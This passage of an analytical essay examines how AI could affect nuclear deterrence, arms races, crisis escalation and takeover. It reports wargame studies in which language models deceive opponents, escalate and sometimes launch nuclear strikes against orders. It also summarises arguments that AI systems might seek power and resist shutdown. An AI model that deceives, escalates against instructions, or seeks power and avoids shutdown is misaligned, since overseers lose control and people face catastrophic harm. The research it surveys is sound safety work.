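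| How the weapons' fates are connected | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with a 99% chance of destroying each | 2 | 13% |
| One shared fate, with a 99% chance that the attack stops them all | 2 | 99% |
| A 95% chance that the attacker's information is good (99.9% of weapons destroyed) and a 5% chance that decoys fooled it (80% destroyed) | about 2 | 78% |

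The average is nearly the same in each row, so an attacker who knew only the average would know very little. In the last row, about 40 weapons have a one-in-twenty chance of surviving together. Warheads on the same submarine also survive or are destroyed together. Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry as many as 200, so an attacker who overlooked a single vessel could fail completely.

The second row helps explain why Rodriguez, the interviewer, sums up cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. But governments have long known that command is a weak point. British prime ministers write sealed instructions for submarine commanders to open if they lose contact with London, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation. States can also keep nuclear networks physically separate from the internet. Fearon adds that disrupting command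 would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

### Wonder weapons and short leads

AI might suddenly produce a weapon that gives whoever has it first a decisive military advantage. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee based on a paper with his RAND colleague Joel Predd, calls this a "wonder weapon" and lists it first among the five problems. His example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot answer with one of its own. The victim's nuclear weapons might still work, however. His second problem is a broader shift in the balance of power, and he notes that adopting a new technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first.

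Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the stronger claim that even a lead of months could be decisive. He made it in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series widely read in the technology industry and the US government. Like Kokotajlo, he reasoned that a short lead is worth more when technology advances faster. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

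That war shows how badly an army can lose to one with much better technology. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them for years. A country with a lead of a few months in AI might have only designs for new weapons. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore also requires AI to overcome nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists him among those who worry that it could, by finding a rival's hidden weapons and building a missile defense that lets nothing through.

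*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case that a lead in AI could let a country defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has always been too expensive to prepare on the necessary scale. For example, if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country defending against missiles loses the competition however rich it is. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford the satellites, missiles and interceptors for a disarming strike, while its rivals would still pay the old prices for anything they built in response.

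Pimpale offers the accounts of two space-launch companies as evidence, but they support a smaller saving. Research and administration make up between 49% and 69% of the companies' spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three, and the $10 million interceptor would still cost over $3 million. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce the cost of production and parts. Pimpale thinks it could, since much of the price of a specialized component covers earlier research and testing. But even a tenfold cut would only lower the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. In Pimpale's example of a reversal, the interceptor's price falls to $100,000, a hundredfold cut.

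A defender can also respond with measures cheaper than another missile. Lalwani mentions decoys and netting over roads, and Winter-Levy suggests making mobile launchers drive faster. These measures need little technology and enlarge the area an attacker has to search and strike.

### Near certainty without a test

Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then order an attack that no one could rehearse against the real target. Winter-Levy points out that the president would be launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

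Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success, because thousands of uncertain steps would all have to work. An operation with 1,000 independent steps succeeds 90% of the time if each step works 99.99% of the time, but only 37% of the time if each works 99.9% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a step works more than 99.99% of the time takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. An army can test its missiles and computers separately and include backups, but it cannot run thousands of trials against an enemy's real countermeasures.

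The need to be certain of destroying every enemy weapon deters cautious leaders more than reckless ones. A government that expected to lose everything anyway might accept a 90% chance of success, and so might an AI system. Pimpale argues that a country able to disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage even without attacking. That leverage would depend on the rivals believing that none of their weapons would survive, but they would know about decoys and hiding places that the stronger country did not.

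A sudden breakthrough could leave a rival exposed before it had time to respond. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. Rivals would see thousands of new interceptors or a network of ocean sensors being built, but they might get no warning of software that made better use of intelligence a country already collected. A brief, hidden opportunity is therefore more likely to come from better analysis than from new hardware. But the attacker would also need time to test the system, change its military plans and rehearse, all without provoking the other side. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, but it still could not be confident of destroying every other Soviet weapon at the same moment.

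The dispute over how much a superintelligence could change this is partly about method. Fearon objects that if we can assume it has any ability the laws of physics allow, no defense is worth discussing. He prefers to look for limits. For example, no AI can predict which plan a general will choose if he decides by tossing a coin in private. Rendall and colleagues reply that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This comparison is a good argument against treating a list of known methods as complete, but it gives no reason to think that an unknown method exists or that a lead of a few months would be enough to find it.

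Fearon concedes that nuclear weapons would not protect a country from an AI that could control its leaders' minds. He considers this fanciful, and the persuasion experiments described earlier found nothing close to it. A rival could still lose control of its weapons through bribery, a coup or a political collapse, even if no one could find its submarines.

### Quantity, hiding, command and cyber defense

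Military advantage also depends on how AI changes ordinary warfare. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND study from January, divides the question into quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus cyber defense. Its preliminary conclusion is that the US military should use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which commanders set goals and let subordinates decide how to reach them.

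ScienceBlog describes an example from the study in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones in a mathematical model from the First World War era. Under Lanchester's square law, which dates from the same period, 300 drones would each need to be about ten times as effective to hold off 950, though real battles rarely follow the law closely.

If the study is right, a country with slightly worse AI can stay competitive by building more, hiding better and letting its units act on their own when communications fail. Deception and decentralized command would also help protect a retaliatory force. But RAND's recommendations are for the leader, which could also use its AI to hide and to build in quantity. These methods would help a rival with large factories and slightly worse AI much more than a poor country with bad AI.

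Fearon guesses that AI would favor defenders on the ground, since attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. He also suggests that cyberattacks might make both sides less confident in any complicated operation, because neither could be sure its own systems were sound. Alex Weisiger's argument that no strategic genius can make a gamble safe also applies to a disarming strike, which may be the largest gamble a state could take.

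### The danger of believing it

Fear of a disarming strike can cause a war even if no such strike is possible. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* includes among its threats to civilization a military technology that sets off an arms race in which striking first brings a decisive advantage. Both sides may then attack only because each expects the other to.

Suppose leaders rate being attacked first as a loss of 100 and attacking first as a loss of 80, since enough enemy weapons would survive to do terrible damage. If *p* is the chance that the rival is about to attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100 × *p*, so attacking first makes sense only if *p* is above 80%. If leaders come to believe that AI has reduced the loss from attacking first to 40, the threshold drops to 40%. Each side knows the other can do the same calculation, which gives both more reason to be afraid. Fearon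 thinks war is more likely to start from this mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned attack in peacetime.

The same logic applies to AI projects. A *preventive attack* aims to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more to such attacks than what AI can do. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons.

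*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a little evidence from a series of simulated crises over the arrival of AI that matches people at most tasks. Participants who thought this AI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required cutting short the US government's normal procedures. Real leaders have more to lose than the participants did, but they might also have less time.

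Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a determined rival, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. China and the United States already have a reason to fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

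People who accept this danger disagree about whether speed makes it worse. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the greatest risk comes from a long period in which nobody knows how capable anyone else's AI is, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage objects that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Openness is the weak point in Kreps's proposal, because a country that believes a decisive advantage is possible has a strong reason to hide how close it is to achieving one.

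### Sabotage, racing and pausing

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of attack as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone, first with cyberattacks and, if those fail, with strikes on data centers. If every country expects this, they argue, none will race. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

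Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones hold. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay the American effort by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole prediction.

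The first claim conflicts with the case for nuclear deterrence. If China trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it whatever American AI can do, it has much less reason to attack data centers. The threat of sabotage is therefore most credible when leaders think retaliation can fail, which is also when a crisis is most dangerous. There is also no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable to a rival. Delaney notes that a country could expand its computing power so gradually that no single step provoked a response, though some uncertainty about what would provoke one might deter it.

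Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, pursuing it gives rivals a motive for war, and its makers might fail to control an AI that powerful. They see the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. They reject the common description of it as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

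*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that either description can be right, depending on the stakes. In its model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a country's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if it wins by racing, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe −*C*, so *W* is the size of the winner's advantage and *C* is how bad it would be to lose control.

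For two equally capable countries, and with the lower of the model's two settings for uncertainty, the formulas imply that a country does better to pause than to race if *C* is above a threshold. That threshold is about 2.6*W* − 1 if the rival pauses and about 9.9*W* − 1 if the rival races.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Both race | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
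| 1 (winner takes all) | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 5.9 | *C* above 5.9 |
| 0.3 | never | *C* up to 2.0 | *C* above 2.0 |

Whether an AI lead could be decisive therefore also affects whether pausing makes sense. If nuclear weapons keep the loser safe, *W* is small, and even a fairly modest fear of losing control justifies a pause. Governments that believe the winner takes all would have to regard a catastrophe as far worse before they stopped racing.

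Unequal rivals behave differently from equal ones. Suppose the winner takes all, *C* is 2, and the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both made the same choice. The leader then does best by pausing, whatever its rival does, and the country behind does best by racing. This contradicts the common assumption that the leader is always the one that needs to be restrained.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves a lot out. It assumes that the two countries choose only once and agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and that a pause is perfectly safe. Real governments may also doubt the 15%. Roussel and colleagues think official concern has grown, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which nearly amounts to assuming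 that *W* equals 1. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a basic model of the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each country does best to sabotage the other. Adding wonder weapons, the option of striking first, or repeated play makes the rivalry less stable, although repetition often helps players cooperate in other games. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up and threaten both sides, such as AI that neither can control. A separate RAND study treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choice depends on how the two countries weigh a first-mover advantage against the risks of going fast.

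A government may have to prepare without knowing which of these models fits. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals produce, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The idea draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first, and it can build that confidence without other countries' agreement.

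This advice conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy* on a practical point. Delaney observes that someone who wants deterrence by sabotage to work should favor remote data centers and imperfect security, so that rivals can see what is happening and stop it without killing many people. Frelinger and Mueller would instead make the industry more resilient. Their approach needs time, because countermeasures have to keep up with weapons that AI may be improving very quickly. A data center that can withstand foreign sabotage would also be harder for outsiders to shut down if its owners lost control of the AI inside.

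## How AI advice could escalate a crisis

Nuclear weapons deter deliberate attacks, but they protect much less against a war that starts by mistake. An AI system can help cause such a war without superhuman skill. If officers believe a wrong assessment from it and have no time to check, their government may do something that the other side sees as aggression. The other side, perhaps also advised by an AI, then has to decide quickly how to respond.

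### The Chinese ship

In September 2026 CNN disclosed a case that followed part of this sequence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then examined the intelligence more closely and called off the operation.

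The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence work. Officers can usually assume that whoever wrote a properly formatted report also did the analysis behind it, but AI can produce the same format even when the analysis is bad.

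CNN's account relies on four unnamed people, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war." The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was bound. Boarding it might have led only to an angry diplomatic dispute. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. People made that mistake without AI, and it did not start a war, but diplomats had weeks to resolve it. In 2026 the aircraft took off before anyone had properly checked the report.

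### AI in military decisions

Armed forces are adopting these tools quickly. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force. Schuler reports that the strategy covers decision support from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the process of finding and attacking a target. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and people to exercise appropriate judgment over its use. In practice, organizations use different systems and safety procedures, and they have no common standard for verifying AI output.

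NATO uses a version of Maven called Maven Smart System NATO, which it bought from the American company Palantir in 2025 for its operational headquarters. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project begun in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. NATO says the system uses language models among other kinds of AI, and lists its purposes as targeting, planning, combining intelligence and speeding up decisions. To judge the risk, one would need to know how often officers reject the system's suggestions, and the public description gives little information about this.

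The Pentagon launched a more ambitious project, Agent Network, in June 2026. Its AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing and oversight.

Continuous scanning can produce many false alarms even when a system is accurate. Suppose an AI screens 10,000 ships, one of which carries weapons components, and judges 99% of ships correctly. It will probably flag the right ship, but it will also flag about 100 innocent ones, so a flagged ship has only about a 1% chance of carrying the components. People can sort through 100 alarms in a few weeks, but not in an hour.

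Richard and colleagues point out that AI agents also hand work to one another, which speeds up activity and leaves less time between an error and its effect on what commanders see. Richard and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that a system has human oversight just because an operator is present.

The same limitation applies to promises about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use them. A president could keep that promise while relying on AI to write the warning, estimate the enemy's intentions and draw up the list of options.

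### Language models in wargames

Researchers can't observe AI advising a government through a real nuclear crisis, so they have used simulations. In an early study, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation at the start. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalation, but most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. Some models deceived others without being told to or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

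Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) notes that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their responses changed with the scenario. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people, since describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated decisions.

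*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February, reports a longer and more detailed simulation. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

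On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then declared an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the declared intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Both sides moved at the same time. In general, the more aggressive side gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive its action was, and a large enough lead ended the game. Actions at the nuclear levels had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more aggressive, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

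The models often deceived each other. Claude's actions matched its declarations 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At middle levels, between 200 and 500 on Payne's 1,000-point scale, it went further than it had declared 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its declarations only half the time overall. A record of honesty at low stakes could make an opponent trust a model too much later. A false declaration could not mislead the opponent about the current turn, because each side saw the other's declaration only after the turn.

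Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. In the table, the wins exclude games between copies of the same model, but the nuclear percentages include them.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the level of battlefield nuclear use | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
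| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

Payne reports that 95% of games involved battlefield nuclear weapons and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack, such as one on major cities. The first figure may overstate actual use, because Payne's scale ranks threats against cities above limited nuclear strikes. A game with such a threat therefore counts toward the 95% even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned slightly less extreme actions by GPT-5.2 into full attacks.

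No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or withdrawal. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

The deadline results matter most for judging whether a model would be a safe adviser. GPT-5.2 was cautious without a deadline and lost every game against the other models. When it faced a deadline, it won most of its games, and its median peak on the 1,000-point scale rose from 175 to 900. Payne suggests that training to avoid harmful answers gave GPT-5.2 a habit of restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override. An evaluator who saw only the games without deadlines might have concluded that GPT-5.2 was too passive to be dangerous.

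This comparison has weaknesses. If deadlines made no difference, a split in GPT-5.2's wins at least this uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The scenarios also differed in other ways. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

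The other models failed to foresee GPT-5.2's change of behavior. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with one turn left before the deadline, and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude was the most accurate forecaster of the three on average. A leader who relied on its forecasts in earlier turns would have had little warning that this one was wrong.

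Much stronger models have since overtaken all three, so Payne's percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would do. His tests are still useful, particularly for showing that a model can be cautious in one setting and extremely aggressive in another.

### The model or the game

Researchers disagree about why language models escalate. Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of both 2024 studies, told Politico that it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". She said her team did not know why. The Decoder reports that the team suspects the training data is the cause, because the literature tends to highlight conflict.

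*I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) develops this explanation. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and far fewer authors have written about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on enemies believing them. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach the public record, so a model trained on published text learns a distorted picture of how leaders think.

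In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) instead suspect that the design of the games causes the escalation. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, but they did carry out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new battlefield nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war. The game turned nuclear after they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

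In Payne's game, the rules reward the more aggressive side and the scenarios describe terrible consequences for backing down. A refusal to make concessions may therefore be partly an attempt to win by the rules. Players were also instructed to justify any action milder than the one they expected from their opponent. Automation itself may make escalation more likely. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI cites a 2021 study which found that heavily computerized wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use, though the study came out before language models were common in such games.

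League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say their results cannot settle the matter. Their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Its players started without assigned goals and had no menu of moves. Researchers could separate the effects of these differences by running many games with several models and varying the goal and the menu independently.

Existing results suggest that neither the model nor the game alone explains everything. In Payne's alliance scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in the same scenario, so the choice of model mattered. League and Dawson's players escalated when their goal changed, so the game mattered too. The language of the instructions can also matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* describes research in which some models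 recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) investigates whether cultural associations in a language's texts can strengthen restraint.

If the goal causes the escalation, that is not very reassuring. Military staffs usually work toward an objective they have been given, and in a border crisis that objective could easily be to settle the dispute on their own country's terms. A government might reduce the danger by also telling its AI to avoid nuclear war and to look for acceptable concessions. But the AI would have to keep following those instructions late in a crisis, when defeat looked close.

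Panda and Reddie also object to calling these experiments wargames, since the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgment. They think a game between language models reveals something about the models but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Evidence about the models is useful for assessing the risk from AI advice, but it doesn't show how officials would respond to that advice. Payne's models acted as leaders, whereas a real adviser has to convince an official who may distrust it, ask someone else or refuse. The persuasion experiments described earlier give some reason for concern, because the AI's influence in them depended more on how many factual claims it made than on how many were accurate.

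### Why good behavior in a game is not enough

A game can expose a dangerous tendency, but it cannot prove that a system is safe. If a model gets through 60 simulated crises without giving dangerous advice, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 20. Even that limit applies only if real crises resemble the simulated ones. In a real crisis, the enemy might also feed the system false information that no tester had thought of.

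Richard and colleagues found a more general problem when they reviewed 240 documented methods for testing and evaluating systems. The methods depend on eight assumptions, and AI agents weaken all of them. For example, testers usually assume that the army will use the same system they tested. An agent that remembers its previous work may behave differently a week later, even if nobody has updated it. It may also choose new sources of information, and one agent's mistake becomes part of the next agent's instructions.

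Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot support broad claims about how such a system will behave in the field. Testers may still be able to support narrower claims, for example that software will block certain actions or that the system works within a carefully defined mission. The researchers also want test results to come with conditions under which they expire, and a named person to be responsible for whatever uncertainty remains. Such a rule might have helped with the Chinese ship if it had required someone to check the original evidence before any aircraft took off.

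### Small risks over many years

A small annual risk becomes large if it continues for long enough. If the chance of a nuclear war in any year is *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a serious crisis between nuclear powers had a 10% chance of happening in any year, and each crisis had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the risk of nuclear war would be 0.5% a year, or about 22% over fifty years. Nobody knows the real yearly risk. AI advice would change the total risk by making each crisis more or less dangerous.

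| Effect of AI on the danger of each crisis | Annual risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 0.25% | 2.5% | 12% | 22% |
| No effect | 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| Doubles it | 1% | 10% | 40% | 63% |

A government would struggle to tell which row applied to it. With one crisis every ten years on average, decades could pass before there were enough crises for anyone to notice that AI had doubled the danger. A long peace would be weak evidence that the systems were safe, since even in the bottom row the chance of getting through the first ten years is 90%.

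The risk also need not stay constant. If it started at 0.5% a year and halved every decade, the total would be about 9% over fifty years and would never exceed 10%, however long one waited. Whether AI makes an accidental war likely in the long run therefore depends heavily on whether governments learn from near misses, including those they would prefer to keep secret. (Whether a nuclear war could cause human extinction is a separate question.)

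### How AI could prevent mistakes

AI could also make a mistaken war less likely. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide whether the alarm was real. He judged it false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. An AI system that quickly compared the satellite data with data from other sensors, and explained why sunlight might have caused the alarm, could have given him better reasons for his decision. It might also help an officer with worse judgment than Petrov's.

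The same tools could also slow a crisis down by helping people check evidence before they act. If analysts need three hours to trace the evidence behind a report and an AI can do it in ten minutes, commanders can see the results before they send aircraft. A second system could look for innocent explanations of a suspicious cargo. AI now roughly matches professional forecasters on many short-term questions, so it could also warn leaders when they are too sure of what an enemy will do.

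Panda and Reddie are skeptical of AI as a substitute for human players in wargames, but they see it as valuable for preparing people. It could write richer scenarios, help players think through how an adversary might respond, and identify afterward where players' stated reasons did not match their decisions. They also want strategists to write more about restraint and about living with defeat. Future models would learn from this writing, and human leaders might need it too.

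A second check helps more when its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose analysts let 5% of false alarms through and an AI catches 80% of those, so that only 1% of false alarms reach a commander. If the same model wrote the report it is checking, it may repeat its own error and catch almost none of them. It would be safer for the checker to work from the original evidence, without seeing the first system's conclusion.

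Governments may also produce more analysis as AI makes it easier. If AI cut the error rate of intelligence reports to a fifth but helped analysts write ten times as many, commanders would receive twice as many false reports. They would then need more people to check the reports, or strict limits on which ones could lead them to move forces.

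## Who would use such power, and whether humanity could survive it

Unlike a war, a takeover happens only if someone attempts it. An AI system that could outplan every government would harm nobody if it only designed bridges. A catastrophic takeover requires either an AI system that pursues power for itself or people who use AI to get it. It also requires that the losers can never recover.

### Why an AI system might seek power

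Suppose an AI system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. More computers would help, and so would money to buy them. The system would calculate nothing after someone switched it off, so it would also have a reason to prevent that. Much the same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Bostrom concluded in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue survival, resources and a few other intermediate goals, whatever they ultimately wanted. Philosophers call this thesis *instrumental convergence*. Bostrom combines it with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. If both are true, an AI could be dangerous to people without being hostile to them, because they might be in its way.

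Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help AI systems achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many AI systems would try to gain some power.
- Many AI systems would try to gain so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad doesn't dispute that power is useful, but he thinks the leading arguments fail to show that AIs would seek it on a catastrophic scale. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Likewise, an AI would accept disempowering people to achieve its goal only if it were almost completely unconcerned about what happens to them.

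In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes a similar point about the drawbacks of seeking power. Being a billionaire would help him too, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that seeking power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming something about what the system wants. That answer seems incomplete, because a high chance of failure counts against a plan whatever the goal, and more capable systems fail less often.

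Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. He considers the thesis more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. If the earlier claims about strategy, weapons and speed are correct, the systems they describe would have that chance.

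### What the theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing in 2021. They define the power of a situation as

((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V − R]

where V is the total reward that the best plan from that point would earn, R is the reward for the starting situation itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. E stands for the average over all the goals the system might have. A situation therefore has high power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

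Turner and colleagues prove that situations with more options tend to have more power. Of all the ways to shuffle rewards among the possible states of the world, at least as many favor the choice that keeps more options open as favor the alternative. Shutdown leaves only one option, staying off. If a system can settle permanently into any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and ranks them at random, it will rank shutdown first one time in ten.

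Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we count the states. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of states in which a system does something harmless, like counting sheep, and which it can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has 91 states and the rest of the world still has nine, a random ranking puts a Dreamland state first 91% of the time. If most AI systems really would choose Dreamland, the danger would be easy to remove. More plausibly, an intelligent system would see that all 91 states are much the same, in which case counting states can't tell us much about its attitude to shutdown either.

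He also points out that a system acts on the goals it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If it values being switched off above everything, it will accept shutdown, even if most shuffled versions of its goals would lead it to resist. Power in these theorems means only the ability to achieve one's goals, which might include saving the whales.

Gallow examines an AI whose desires are random, so that knowing how much it values one outcome gives no information about how much it values another. In a single choice between two actions, such as surviving or shutting down, this AI is equally likely to prefer either.

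When the AI has three or more actions to choose from, it is more likely to choose some than others. An action with several possible outcomes is worth their probability-weighted average value, and averages of random values tend to be middling. An action with a certain result is therefore more often the best choice, and also more often the worst. Suppose one action has a certain result and two others each have four equally likely results. If the values follow a normal distribution, the AI picks the first action about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. The first action's share can't rise above half, however uncertain the other two become.

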